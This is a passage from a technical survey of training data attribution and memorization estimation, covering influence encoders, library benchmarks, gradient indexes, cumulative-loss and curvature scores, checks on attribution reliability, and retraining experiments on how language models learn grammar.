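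An encoder with 68 million parameters was 35 times faster than running LoGra on the target model, which has 4 billion parameters, and 18 times faster than running LoGra on a 1.7-billion-parameter model used in place of the target. The encoder's speed made up for its training after 7,100 texts compared with running LESS on this smaller model, and after 25,000 compared with LoGra. Training on 300 samples was enough for the encoder to match the target's ranking of texts better than the smaller models did. That ranking used each text's average influence over all queries, so the result doesn't show how well the encoder identifies the texts that influenced a single answer.

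Two further tests are closer to practical use. In the first, each method had to find 66 toxic examples among 10,000 conversations and was scored by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.007 for a random one. In the second, each method had to find the texts that state a given fact and was scored by the share of those texts it ranked in its top 50.

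| Method | Toxic examples: score | Toxic examples: seconds | Facts: share found | Facts: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influcoder | 0.646 | 126, plus 247 for setup | 0.460 | 7, plus 462 for setup |
| LESS | 0.659 | 4,801 | 0.499 | 2,607 |
| GradSim (gradient similarity) | 0.631 | 1,373 | 0.493 | 889 |
| Encoder without this training | 0.544 | 126 | 0.279 | 8 |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 0.292 | – | 0.349 | – |

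The encoder loses little accuracy, and it outperforms the untrained version, which shows that it learned something about influence beyond similar meaning. Keyword search did poorly here, although it beat TracIn on the invented functions and rules that Yu and colleagues tested. It would do better as a first filter than these scores suggest, because a filter can pass on thousands of candidates instead of 50.

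Kachler and colleagues report that accuracy drops significantly on kinds of data that the encoder didn't see in training. An engineer looking for something unexpected in a large, mixed corpus faces this problem. The encoder also learns from cosines of LoRA gradients, so it reproduces their errors, including the error from leaving out the Hessian.

### Measurements from two libraries

*dattri-LLM* has the most extensive speed comparison, which tests its own library and three others on the same four H200 GPUs. The table gives the number of 512-token training sequences processed per second. A dash means the library ran out of memory or couldn't split the model across GPUs.

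| Library | Gradient product, 1.5B | Gradient product, 14B | Gradient product, 110B | EK-FAC, 1.5B | EK-FAC, 14B | EK-FAC, 110B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dattri-LLM | 299 | 49.9 | 6.9 | 174 | 38.6 | 5.6 |
| Bergson | 57.9 | 24.6 | 4.9 | 1.7 | – | – |
| Kronfluence | 111 | – | – | 2.3 | – | – |
| LogIX | 46.5 | 17.2 | – | 37.5 | 12.2 | – |

The hundredfold gap between dattri-LLM and Bergson on EK-FAC is misleading. Each run scored only 512 sequences, so fitting the EK-FAC matrices, which a user does once per model, makes up a large share of the total time. The dattri-LLM runs also used projected matrices, while Bergson and Kronfluence used full-sized ones. In a separate test on one GPU with full-sized matrices and equal batches, EK-FAC took 223 seconds with dattri-LLM, 278 with Bergson and 347 with Kronfluence.

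Memory use also differs. For EK-FAC on a model with 3 billion parameters and one sequence at a time, LogIX used 8.2 GB, dattri-LLM 12.9 GB, Kronfluence 73.7 GB and Bergson 90.8 GB. For the plain gradient product, dattri-LLM, LogIX and Bergson all used less than 9 GB, so most of the difference comes from the size of the EK-FAC matrices. *Bergson* reports a similar limit on eight A100 GPUs, where the library could handle models with up to 72 billion parameters for the gradient product but only 14 billion for EK-FAC.

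To see how compression affects accuracy, the dattri-LLM developers fine-tuned three models on 512 short texts. They then repeated each run with one of 50 texts removed and compared the changes in loss with the estimated effects. The table shows the rank correlation between the two and the time to score all the texts for 64 queries on one GPU.

| Method | GPT-2 (124M) | Qwen2.5 (1.5B) | OLMo-3 (7B) |
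|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, full size | 0.664 (17 s) | 0.434 (447 s) | 0.402 (3,444 s) |
| EK-FAC, projected to 64 × 64 | 0.699 (15 s) | 0.420 (50 s) | 0.303 (126 s) |
| AdamW-influence, 512 entries per layer | 0.680 (10 s) | 0.526 (51 s) | 0.437 (73 s) |
| AdamW-influence, 8,192 entries per layer | 0.762 (28 s) | 0.639 (103 s) | 0.633 (170 s) |
| AdamW-influence, full size | 0.845 (1,137 s) | Out of memory | Out of memory |

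As in the tests by Deng and colleagues, the shortened versions of AdamW-influence use random subsets of the gradient's entries. Projection did not clearly harm EK-FAC on the two smaller models, but on the largest it lowered the correlation by a quarter while making the calculation 27 times faster. This may be because the same 64 × 64 numbers have to represent larger layers, but with one run per model that is only a guess. Matching the formula to the optimizer helped more than keeping full-sized gradients, since AdamW-influence with the larger subset of entries beat full EK-FAC on every model. The runs were short (16 steps) and used a low learning rate, conditions in which AdamW-influence works best.

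The accuracy test in *Bergson* also suggests that compression isn't the main source of error. On GPT-2, TrackStar, an influence-function method that projects its gradients, had an LDS of 0.18, compared with 0.26 for uncompressed EK-FAC and 0.39 for SOURCE. MAGIC, which differentiates through the entire training run, reached 0.98. But MAGIC ran out of memory on the 1.5-billion-parameter model in the dattri-LLM tests, even on a GPU with 183 GB.

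### Building an index and querying it

Short gradients let the engineer split the work into two stages. The engineer first computes the gradient of every training example, compresses it and stores it in an *index*. For each query, the engineer then computes one more gradient and compares it with the stored ones.

Choe and colleagues built such an index for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a billion tokens of text, about 1.9 million sequences. At the speed they measured, building it takes 59 hours on one A100 GPU. The index occupies 3.5 TB (1.8 MB per sequence), and scoring all sequences for 256 queries takes under two hours. EK-FAC's gradients were too large to store, so the method had to recompute them for every four queries. Choe and colleagues estimate that it would need 11,300 GPU-hours for the same 256 queries. At their price of $4 per GPU-hour, that is about $45,000, compared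 with roughly $240 for LoGra plus 11 cents an hour for the disk.

This comparison makes the index look better than it is. An engineer who knows all 256 queries in advance can compute their gradients first, keep them in memory and go through the training data just once. *Bergson* offers this option, which saves only the scores. It needs hardly any storage and can use uncompressed gradients, as long as the queries' gradients fit in memory. An index pays off when new queries arrive later:

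cost with an index = one pass over the training data + one scan of the index per batch of queries

cost without an index = one pass over the training data per batch of queries

A pass over the data takes 59 hours and a scan of the index takes under two, so building the index is worthwhile once there is a second batch of questions. For a single investigation with a fixed list of questions, streaming the data once takes less time and avoids compression errors.

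It is still faster to run queries in batches, because reading the index takes the same time however many queries there are. At the measured speeds, LoGra needs about 81 minutes to score all sequences for four queries and 105 minutes for 256. Compressing the index further shortens the reading time. *Follow the Gradient* (2026), which traces losses in a model's safety back to training data, uses the column-and-row form to store 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024. In *LoRIF*, this form reduced the data to load about 40-fold and cut the total query time to 11 seconds. *Bergson* can also use an approximate nearest-neighbour search, which finds most of the top matches without comparing the query with every stored gradient.

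To study a behaviour rather than a single answer, an engineer can average the gradients of many example answers and use the average as one query. With plain dot products, the resulting score equals the average of the separate scores. With normalized gradients, the two can differ, because an answer with a large gradient may dominate the average unless the engineer normalizes each gradient first.

An index is valid only for the parameters used to compute it. TracInCP needs a separate index for each checkpoint, so using five checkpoints would increase storage from 3.5 TB to 17.5 TB. Fine-tuning the model again changes its gradients, so a team that updates its model every week might use each index for only one batch of queries.

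## Cheaper scores from training losses and input gradients

Finding which examples a network memorized doesn't require an index of gradients. Networks usually learn typical examples early and highly memorized ones late, so measurements taken during one training run can serve as a proxy for the memorization score. Each score in this section sums an example's loss, input gradient or loss curvature over training, and none requires a parameter gradient for each example.

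### Why an input gradient takes so little work

The *input gradient* of a photograph is the list of slopes of its loss with respect to its pixel values. A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so its input gradient has 3,072 entries, while its parameter gradient in a ResNet50 has about 24 million.

The computation is cheaper too. Take a layer with weights W. Let the columns of A be the inputs that each example in the batch sends into the layer, and let the columns of G be the slopes of each example's loss at the layer's outputs. The backward pass computes two products:

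slopes for the weights = G Aᵀ

slopes for the inputs = Wᵀ G

The product G Aᵀ sums over all the examples, while Wᵀ G keeps a separate column for each one. Training already computes Wᵀ G at every layer after the first to pass gradients backwards, so computing the gradients with respect to the pixels takes just one more multiplication, at the first layer.

For example, suppose a model predicts θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ with θ = (3, 4), and the loss is half the squared error. A batch contains x = (1, 1) with an error of −1 and x = (1, 2) with an error of 2. The parameter gradients, error times x, are (−1, −1) and (2, 4), and summing them over the batch leaves only (1, 3). The input gradients, error times θ, are (−3, −4) and (6, 8), and they stay separate.

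The separation is exact only if the network processes each example independently. Batch normalization, which most ResNets use, rescales each example using averages over the batch, so a pixel in one photograph slightly affects the losses on the others.

### The curvature of the loss around an image

In *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2024) score an image by how sharply the loss on that image curves as its pixels change. This score is also based on a Hessian, but one that contains second derivatives with respect to the pixels instead of the parameters.

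The score is the sum of the squared curvatures in all directions. Without squaring, upward and downward curvature would cancel. For an image with two pixels and curvatures of 2 and −1, the plain sum is 1 and the sum of squares is 5. To estimate the sum without building the matrix:

1. Draw a random vector v with an entry of +1 or −1 for each pixel value.
2. Shift the image by hv, where h is small, such as 0.001 for pixel values between 0 and 1.
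3. Subtract the image's original input gradient from the one at the shifted image, and take the squared length of the difference.
4. Average over n random vectors, and then over the epochs of training.

curvature(i) = average over epochs t and vectors v of ‖∇ₓℓ(xᵢ + hv, θₜ) − ∇ₓℓ(xᵢ, θₜ)‖²

Here ∇ₓ denotes the slopes with respect to the pixels. The formula omits a division by h², which doesn't affect the ranking.

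Averaging over epochs matters because curvature fades once the network fits an image. In a simple two-class model, the curvature is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct label. This product falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to 0.0099 at p = 0.99. By the end of training, the loss can therefore be as flat around a memorized white tiger as around an orange one. On CIFAR-100, Garg and colleagues saw the average curvature of the training images rise until about epoch 20, when overfitting began, and then fall. An older version of the score, which used one direction at the end of training, had a cosine similarity of 0.17 with Feldman and Zhang's memorization scores, compared with 0.82 for the new version.

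### Adding up the loss

Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Memorization Estimation*, use an even simpler score, *cumulative sample loss*:

CSL(i) = sum of ℓ(zᵢ, θₜ) over the steps t of training

Training already computes each example's loss once per epoch, when the example comes up in a batch. The engineer adds this loss to a running total instead of discarding it.

Suppose the loss on an orange tiger over five epochs is 4.6, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the loss on a white tiger is 4.6, 4.1, 2.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The final losses are equal, but the totals are 5.8 and 12.6.

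A sum is also a more stable score than the first epoch in which the network gets an example right. Networks often learn an example, forget it and learn it again, so an early prediction that is correct by chance can make a hard example look easy.

### From late learning to memorization

The theoretical argument for cumulative loss connects it to memorization through learning time:

1. Count an example as learned at the first step T where the squared length of its input gradient, averaged over all steps so far, falls to a threshold τ.
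2. Pixels and first-layer weights enter the network as a product, so the input gradients can't exceed the parameter gradients by more than a certain factor. SGD shrinks the parameter gradients, and this indirectly shrinks the input gradients as well.
3. Slow learning leaves room for memorization: average memorization ≤ κ × average learning time + β/L.
4. Slow learning also requires a high total loss: κ × average learning time ≤ (average CSL − ξ)/L.

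Together these give

average memorization ≤ (average CSL + β − ξ)/L

Here L is the largest possible loss, κ is a constant, and ξ is an offset that brings the total loss into the right range. The proof assumes stability, meaning that leaving out one training example changes the loss on any example by at most β. It also assumes that SGD converges, which requires smoothly changing gradients with limited noise. The usual classification loss has no upper limit, so Ravikumar and colleagues give a version of the result for that loss with L = 1.

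These bounds apply to averages over groups of examples. If a group has a low enough average cumulative loss, its average memorization must also be low, but we can't conclude anything about a single photograph. A high cumulative loss doesn't prove memorization either. If networks never learn an ambiguous image, its cumulative loss is very high, but its memorization score is zero because they fail to predict its label whether or not it is in the training set.

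The stability assumption is hard to reconcile with strong memorization. The loss on a cat image labelled "chair" depends heavily on whether the image was in the training set, so β must be large, which makes the bound not very informative. A more useful version drops β and assumes that networks trained without an example fit it, on average, at least as well as untrained networks do. This assumption can hold over the dataset as a whole even if it fails for the mislabelled cat.

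*Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues, 2024) proves a bound on the memorization of a single example. The bound adds an offset to the example's curvature, and part of that offset is (4m − 1)γ/L, where m is the number of training examples and γ limits the gap between training loss and loss on new data. With 50,000 examples, this term stays under 1, the highest possible memorization score, only if γ is below about 1/200,000 of L. Real image classifiers have much larger gaps, so the evidence for using curvature to estimate memorization comes from experiments.

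### Agreement with the retraining estimate

Ravikumar and colleagues compared several scores with those Feldman and Zhang had published, using an Inception network for CIFAR-100 and a ResNet50 for ImageNet. The table covers all training images.

| Score | CIFAR-100, cosine | CIFAR-100, Pearson | ImageNet, cosine | ImageNet, Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at the end of training | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
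| Number of times forgotten | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| Curvature | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Cumulative loss | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.64 |

The Pearson correlations are more informative than the cosine similarities, because cosine similarity tends to be high when all scores are positive and is close to 1 whenever both lists are nearly constant. Among the 5,000 most memorized CIFAR-100 images, whose scores are all high, cumulative loss had a cosine similarity of 0.93 but a correlation of only 0.40. Cumulative loss is therefore much better at separating memorized images from ordinary ones than at ranking the memorized ones.

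The cosine similarities also depend on the training setup. Garg and colleagues reported 0.82 and 0.72 for curvature, well above the 0.69 and 0.62 in the later comparison. They used a different network, and turning off weight decay lowered their figures to 0.73 and 0.66.

Zhao and Triantafillou (2024), a separate group, checked this in *Scalability of memorization-based machine unlearning*. They averaged the probability of the correct label over the epochs, which is closely related to summing the loss. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, this average had a rank correlation of −0.91 with memorization (negative because networks give the correct label a lower probability on memorized examples), compared with 0.70 for curvature. On CIFAR-10 the figures were −0.80 and 0.69.

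Another score works on a finished network with no training record. It measures how much the network's predictions for each training image change after fine-tuning on images the network hasn't seen. The rank correlation was lower, at 0.62 on CIFAR-100, but computing this score took only 3% as long as training the network.

### The accumulated gradient and early stopping

*Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients* shortens the training run itself. Ravikumar and colleagues accumulate each example's input gradient during training, a score they call *cumulative sample gradient* (CSG). With the squared length from the definition of learning time, it is

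CSG(i) = sum of ‖∇ₓℓ(xᵢ, θₜ)‖² over the steps t until training stops

They found that the input gradients rise, peak and then decline in step with the *weight norm*, the length of the network's parameter vector. The two-parameter model above suggests why. Its input gradient is the error times θ, so the gradient grows as the parameters grow and shrinks as the error shrinks. Their rule is to stop training when the weight norm peaks, which an engineer can detect without a validation set.

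The theory for this score includes an upper bound on the accumulated gradient in terms of memorization, the reverse of the bound for cumulative loss. The score correlated highly with Feldman and Zhang's score. A variant that combines sample gradients with the loss, *Sample Gradient Assisted Loss*, agreed with theirs even more closely.

The reported savings are easiest to compare when measured in training runs. Ravikumar and colleagues count a forward pass as one unit of work and a backward pass as two, so training takes three units per example in each epoch. Computing curvature adds four units for each random vector.

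| Procedure | Equivalent training runs |
|---|---|
| Cumulative gradient, stopped early | About 0.1 |
| Cumulative loss | 1 |
| Curvature, 2 random vectors | 3.7 |
| Curvature, 10 random vectors | 14.3 |
| Retraining on random subsets | 2,000–10,000 |

Computing the cumulative loss is up to 10,000 times faster than retraining and about 14 times faster than the curvature method with ten vectors. Computing the accumulated gradient is about ten times faster again, so it is about 140 times faster than the curvature method and up to 100,000 times faster than retraining.

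These ratios slightly overstate how much computation the two scores save. About 120 networks are enough to estimate memorization on CIFAR-100 with an error of 0.1, so for a rough ranking, cumulative loss reduces computation by a factor of about 120. The tenfold advantage of the accumulated gradient matters only to someone who trains a network just to get the scores. If the network has to be trained to the end anyway, both scores add little computation. In Zhao and Triantafillou's timings, though, recording the average confidence still added about 8% to the training time on CIFAR-100 and 17% on CIFAR-10.

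### Wrong labels and duplicates

Ravikumar and colleagues tested how well the scores find mislabelled examples by changing labels at random in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In a separate test, they added 250 duplicate images. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad example ranks above a randomly chosen good one, so random ranking would give 0.5.

| Score | CIFAR-10, 10% wrong labels | CIFAR-100, 10% wrong labels | CIFAR-10, duplicates | CIFAR-100, duplicates |
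|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative loss | 0.987 | 0.990 | 0.982 | 0.989 |
| Curvature | 0.982 | 0.989 | 0.954 | 0.964 |
| Second-split forgetting | 0.936 | 0.866 | 0.849 | 0.794 |
| First epoch classified correctly | 0.495 | 0.520 | 0.703 | 0.742 |

*Second-split forgetting* trains a network on half of the data, then on the other half, and measures how soon the network forgets each example from the first half.

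Even an AUROC of 0.99 leaves work for a human reviewer. With 1% wrong labels, CIFAR-100 has 500 mislabelled images and 49,500 correct ones. Cumulative loss had an AUROC of 0.989 in this setting, so on average about 540 correct images rank above a mislabelled one. Random label changes are also easier to spot than typical human errors, since a tiger labelled "bicycle" stands out more than a tiger labelled "leopard".

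The lead over curvature is small compared with the effect of the training setup. In Garg and colleagues' own test on CIFAR-100 with 10% wrong labels, curvature scored 0.843, second-split forgetting scored 0.910, and the two combined scored 0.919.

Garg and colleagues also used curvature to find copies of the same image with different labels in the original datasets. When they trained without weight decay, 36 of the 60 highest-curvature images in CIFAR-100 belonged to such pairs, including one pair labelled "girl" and "baby". In ImageNet, 45 of the top 100 did. Feldman and Zhang's scores missed these pairs. Garg and colleagues suggest that the networks used to compute those scores hadn't trained long enough to memorize the pairs.

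Another likely reason is that a network can't give two labels to one image. When both copies are in the training set, it can predict each label about half the time at best. With random subsets of 70%, this limits the average score of an exact pair to about 0.65, well below a true outlier's. The loss on both copies stays high throughout training, so cumulative loss detects them easily. Duplicates that share a label don't cause this conflict, and curvature doesn't detect them.

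### When the average works and the single score doesn't

A test on *diffusion models*, which generate images by removing noise step by step, shows how much the two can differ. In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained such models on sets of 128 to 10,240 images and generated 10,000 images at a time to count near-copies of training images.

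Average curvature on the training images rose with the share of copies. On held-out images, it followed the training curve at first, then diverged as copying increased sharply. The held-out loss, which engineers normally watch, kept falling and so didn't reveal the copying. An engineer could use the average curvature to decide when to stop training. But once a model was copying heavily, the curvature of an individual training image didn't predict how often the model reproduced it.

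### Scores that follow the background

You can't tell from a high loss which part of an image was hard to learn. Waterbirds, a standard test dataset, pairs most waterbirds with water and most landbirds with land. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) tracked a network's outputs for landbirds on land and found that it learned the background much faster than the bird. The loss is then high for an ordinary landbird over water, because of the water, and can be low for an unusual landbird on grass.

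They analyse this in a simplified model of a two-class network. If a share α of the images has the usual background, the background dominates early training when

(2α − 1) × strength of the background feature > strength of the bird feature

With α = 0.95, the background needs to be only about 11% stronger. For an initial period, every image with the usual background then has an expected loss below log 2 ≈ 0.69, the loss of an even guess, and every image without it has an expected loss above log 2, regardless of how typical the bird looks. Fazla and Hashemi argue that the effect extends to any score that rises with the loss, including cumulative loss.

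Such a score may still measure memorization correctly, because a network that relies on backgrounds has to memorize the landbird over water. But the score is not evidence that the bird is rare.

The remedy computes two cumulative losses. One network trains with extra weight on the examples that are easiest for it, so it learns mainly the background. A second network trains with the first one's output added to its own, so it learns what the background doesn't explain. Using both scores to select 10% of Waterbirds raised accuracy on the worst-performing group by 11.33% over standard training. The method requires a second training run, and the score is no longer a by-product of training the network the engineer wanted.

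Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi (2025) found in *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* that people who supply data can deliberately inflate both memorization scores and the proxies that take less compute.

Like optimizer discrepancy, these scores give one number per training example and no cross-influence.

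## Checking whether an attribution can be trusted

An attribution method produces a complete ranking for any query, even if its scores are mostly noise. Before deleting data or blaming a document because of a ranking, an engineer can run four checks:

1. **Compare with a cheap ranking.** Rank the same examples by shared words, text embeddings, loss or gradient length. It's a bad sign if the cheap ranking finds the relevant examples just as well, or if the same examples rank first for unrelated queries.
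2. **Use another seed.** Compute the scores again for a model trained with a different seed. If the two lists of top-ranked examples have little in common, the ranking is mostly chance.
3. **Remove and retrain.** Remove the top-ranked group, retrain, and compare the result with removing a random group of the same size. If both removals do the same damage, the scores haven't found the examples that matter.
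4. **Look for near-duplicates.** A low score says little about whether the model learned an example if copies of it remain in the training set.

The third check takes the most computation, and its result depends on what the engineer retrains.

### Three effects a score can estimate

| Target | What to compare | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh training | Average results of new models trained with and without the example | What does the example contribute to training? |
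| Further training | The existing model after more training, with and without the example | How sensitive is this model to the example? |
| Distribution of models | The whole range of results from many trainings, with and without the example | Does the example also affect how much the results vary? |

Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, argue for the second target when an engineer has the training data and a finished model but no checkpoints or training code. This is common with downloaded models. They define the effect of example i on test example j as

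sensitivity = average over seeds of (loss on j after further training without i − loss on j after further training with i)

Subtracting the second loss cancels the effect of the extra training itself.

Wei and colleagues compared the scores from several gradient methods with the results of leaving out training examples. They used four tabular datasets, CIFAR-10 and a collection of sentences labelled by sentiment. They left out 50 or 100 examples, one at a time, and averaged the results over 100 seeds.

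The plain product of gradients had some of the highest agreement at first, but this declined with further training. Agreement for influence functions computed with conjugate gradient or LiSSA held steady or improved, but never reached the best level achieved by the product of gradients.

The formula behind SOURCE suggests why the product of gradients works well at first and then gets worse. After a little further training, an equal push in each direction has moved the parameters about equally far in steep and flat directions, which fits the product of gradients because it treats all directions alike. After a lot of further training, the same push has moved them much further in the flat directions, as an influence function predicts. The formula doesn't explain why influence functions remained less accurate in the experiments, but the reasons may be that real networks don't have constant curvature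 and that damping adds error.

On the image and text data, no method agreed well with further training. This includes TRAK with a single model, although the full method does well on the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which is based on training models from scratch. Good results on one target therefore don't carry over to another.

### Changes that an average hides

Suppose the loss on a test example is 1.0 in every training run that includes photograph i. Without i, the loss is 0.2 in half of the runs and 1.8 in the other half. Removing i has no effect on the average loss, but it makes the loss vary from run to run.

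Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore define influence as a change in the distribution of results. They measure the change in the average, the change in variance (here from 0 to 0.64) and the *Wasserstein distance* (here 0.8), which is roughly how far the results must move to turn one distribution into the other. In a small regression test, the average and the Wasserstein distance identified different training points as most influential. Removing the point with the largest Wasserstein distance changed the average modestly but made the predictions much less certain.

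An engineer can estimate these changes without removing the example and retraining. The engineer trains several networks on the full data, shifts each one's output by its own influence estimate, and compares the shifted outputs with the originals. On MNIST, Mlodozeniec and colleagues used this method to choose digits whose removal would reduce the variance, and retraining without them confirmed the reduction. The standard LDS would miss such effects because it compares only averages.

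Noise alone can make even perfect estimates agree poorly with leave-one-out retraining. Suppose the true effects of removing single examples typically differ by 0.01, while the loss varies by 0.1 between seeds. Perfect estimates would then have a correlation of only about 0.07 with the results of one pair of runs per example. Measuring one effect to within 0.005 would take about 1,600 runs, half with the example and half without it.

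Running more seeds can show whether noise is causing the disagreement. If it is, agreement should keep rising as the noise averages out. In the further-training experiments, most of the improvement came within the first 10 or 20 seeds, and agreement on images and text was still low with 100, so noise can't explain all of the disagreement there.

### Cheap rankings are hard to beat

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models* (2026) compares documents with several simple measures that could serve as baselines. BM25, TF-IDF and Jaccard similarity compare the words in two texts. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words the texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. Two other measures use embedding models with 8 billion parameters, which require a forward pass for each text but no gradients.

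*DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution on language models, shows that such baselines can be strong. One of its tests uses 6,708 training texts, with ten supporting texts for each fact. The table gives the share of supporting texts that each method ranked in its top 50.

| Method | Pythia, 1 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.780 | 0.858 |
| Similarity of the model's internal representations | 0.120 | 0.450 |
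| Gradient similarity | 0.226 | 0.129 |
| LESS | 0.174 | 0.165 |
| EK-FAC | 0.132 | 0.087 |

The gap was even wider in Yu and colleagues' test with decoys, where the keyword search scored 0.96, EK-FAC scored 0.06, and LoGra and TRAK both scored 0.00.

An attribution score can be right even if a word search does better on these tests. The tests count a text as relevant if it states the fact, which favours word matching, but a text can affect an answer without stating the fact. The engineer can settle the question by removing each method's top-ranked texts and retraining. If both methods rank the same texts first, though, there was no need to compute gradients, because the word search would have found those texts anyway.

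The natural baselines for self-influence are each example's loss and the length of its gradient. If a self-influence score ranks examples almost exactly as their loss does, it adds little information beyond the loss, which training already computes.

### Stable scores and correct scores

If two seeds each give a list of the top 100 examples out of 50,000, the lists would share 0.2 examples on average by chance. An overlap of five is far above chance but still too low to justify deleting particular examples.

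*f-INE* (2025) presents an attribution method based on hypothesis testing and measures its stability with the *coefficient of variation*, which is the standard deviation of an example's scores across three seeds divided by the absolute value of their mean. Scores of 3, 4 and 5 give 0.25. Averaged over the full dataset, the coefficient was 64% lower for the new method than for LESS. However, the coefficient can become very large when the mean is close to zero. Scores of −1, 0 and 2 give about 4.6, although all three could mean that the example hardly matters. The coefficient is therefore more informative for the top-ranked examples, where the new method was also more stable.

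Scores for groups of examples can be more stable than scores for single examples. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) studies models for tabular data that train on synthetic tasks, where the mechanism that generated each task is known. Across seeds and checkpoints, the stability of the task rankings was 0.85 for influence functions, 0.80 for TracIn and 0.78 for TRAK. For rankings of mechanisms, it was 0.91, 0.84 and 0.84. Task rankings are less stable partly because tasks that teach the same thing can easily swap places. If single ranks change between seeds but group ranks don't, it is safer to act on whole groups.

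Attribution scores must be stable across random seeds to be trusted, but stability doesn't show that they are correct. For example, ranking texts by length would give the same list for every seed without measuring their influence. Influence functions and TracIn can also each be stable and still disagree with each other.

### Removing the sentences that teach grammar

Language models can learn a grammatical rule even when the training data contains few or no direct examples of it. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to find other sentences that help models learn such rules, then checked those sentences by retraining.

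They trained five models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences, varying only the random starting parameters. They tested the models on 15 grammatical phenomena, using pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "themselves" or "herself" after a plural subject. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

Accuracy can't serve as the target for an influence function, because it jumps between right and wrong and so has no useful gradient. Dai and colleagues replaced it with a smooth loss:

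loss for one pair = −log σ(m)

Here m is the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one, and σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). The gradient is small for pairs the model already gets clearly right, so the scores mostly reflect pairs for which its preference is weak.

The researchers ranked all training sentences with EK-FAC and set aside those that contained the phenomenon. They removed the 60,000 highest-ranked of the remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained from the same starting parameters with the same data order. For comparison, they removed 60,000 random sentences with matching lengths and similar word frequencies, and separately the 60,000 sentences BM25 ranked highest. They measured accuracy on pairs they hadn't used to compute the scores.

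The table shows accuracy in percent for five of the phenomena.

| Phenomenon | Full corpus | Random group removed | BM25 group removed | Influential group removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement with singular and plural nouns | 92.6 | 93.1 | 93.0 | 89.9 |
| "This sketch", not "this sketches" | 94.1 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 85.6 |
| Quantifiers such as "at least 5" | 74.6 | 72.5 | 74.3 | 40.1 |
| "Ever" in sentences with "only" | 81.9 | 83.9 | 82.4 | 42.0 |
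| Reflexives as in "It's herself who" | 55.4 | 50.7 | 58.7 | 6.3 |

Removing the influential group lowered accuracy more than removing the random group for all 15 phenomena and all five models, by a median of about 12 percentage points. Removing a phenomenon's own group lowered its accuracy by a median of 11.4 points, while removing another phenomenon's group lowered it by 0.3. This suggests that the influential sentences were not just useful for language in general.

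The influential sentences often shared part of the phenomenon's structure. They met the structural conditions of the filter for direct examples a median of 4.7 times as often as the random group. Their BM25 similarity to the test sentences was only 1.15 to 1.33 times that of the random group.

The largest drops need more cautious interpretation. If removing the group had only erased what the models had learned, accuracy would fall to about 50%, the level of guessing. At 6.3%, the retrained models pick the wrong sentence about 94% of the time, so removal also changed which sentence they favor. Dai and colleagues note that, for phenomena the models had barely learned, removal may only shift preferences tied to the test's sentence templates.

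The experiment is strong evidence that the group as a whole matters, but it doesn't validate the ranking of sentences within the group. The scores may also miss redundant sentences. Scoring took 190 GPU-hours, while training the 275 models took about 5,700 hours on faster GPUs. Most users could more realistically test one phenomenon with a few seeds.

### What high-scoring sentences have in common with the query

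Retraining can show that a group of texts matters without showing why. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether high-scoring sentences contain the property that a query depends on. They didn't plant artificial examples, but isolated properties that already occur in ordinary text:

1. Filter the sentences with the property out of the training corpus.
2. Train one model on the full corpus and another on the filtered one.
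3. Keep only the queries that the full model gets right and the filtered model gets wrong.
4. Score the training sentences for these queries and count how many of the top ten have the property.

The properties were four grammatical phenomena and a set of facts that each link two names, such as Warsaw and Poland. The researchers trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens from Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. For facts, they also trained a model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They scored samples of about 5 million sentences to save computation.

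They compared K-FAC with GradSim, which ignores the Hessian, and TrackStar, which estimates a substitute for it from the projected gradients. All three used normalized gradients projected to 64 × 64 numbers per layer. They ranked sentences by their influence on the correct version of the query minus their influence on the incorrect version, which cancels much of what the two versions share.

The table shows the average share of the top ten sentences that had the property, for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens.

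| Property | Correct and incorrect versions | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | The boy hurt himself / herself | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |
| Words such as "anymore" | I'm not playing / I'm playing anymore | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few / all cars | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran / Which ran girls | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |

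K-FAC did best on all four phenomena. On facts, TrackStar was slightly ahead, but no method exceeded 35% on Common Corpus or 26% on Wikipedia. BM25 found reflexives perfectly and matched the best method on word order, but did worse on the rest. The comparison on facts is unfair to BM25, because subtracting the score for the incorrect version leaves it searching only for the name in the answer. BM25 did much better when it ranked sentences for the correct version alone.

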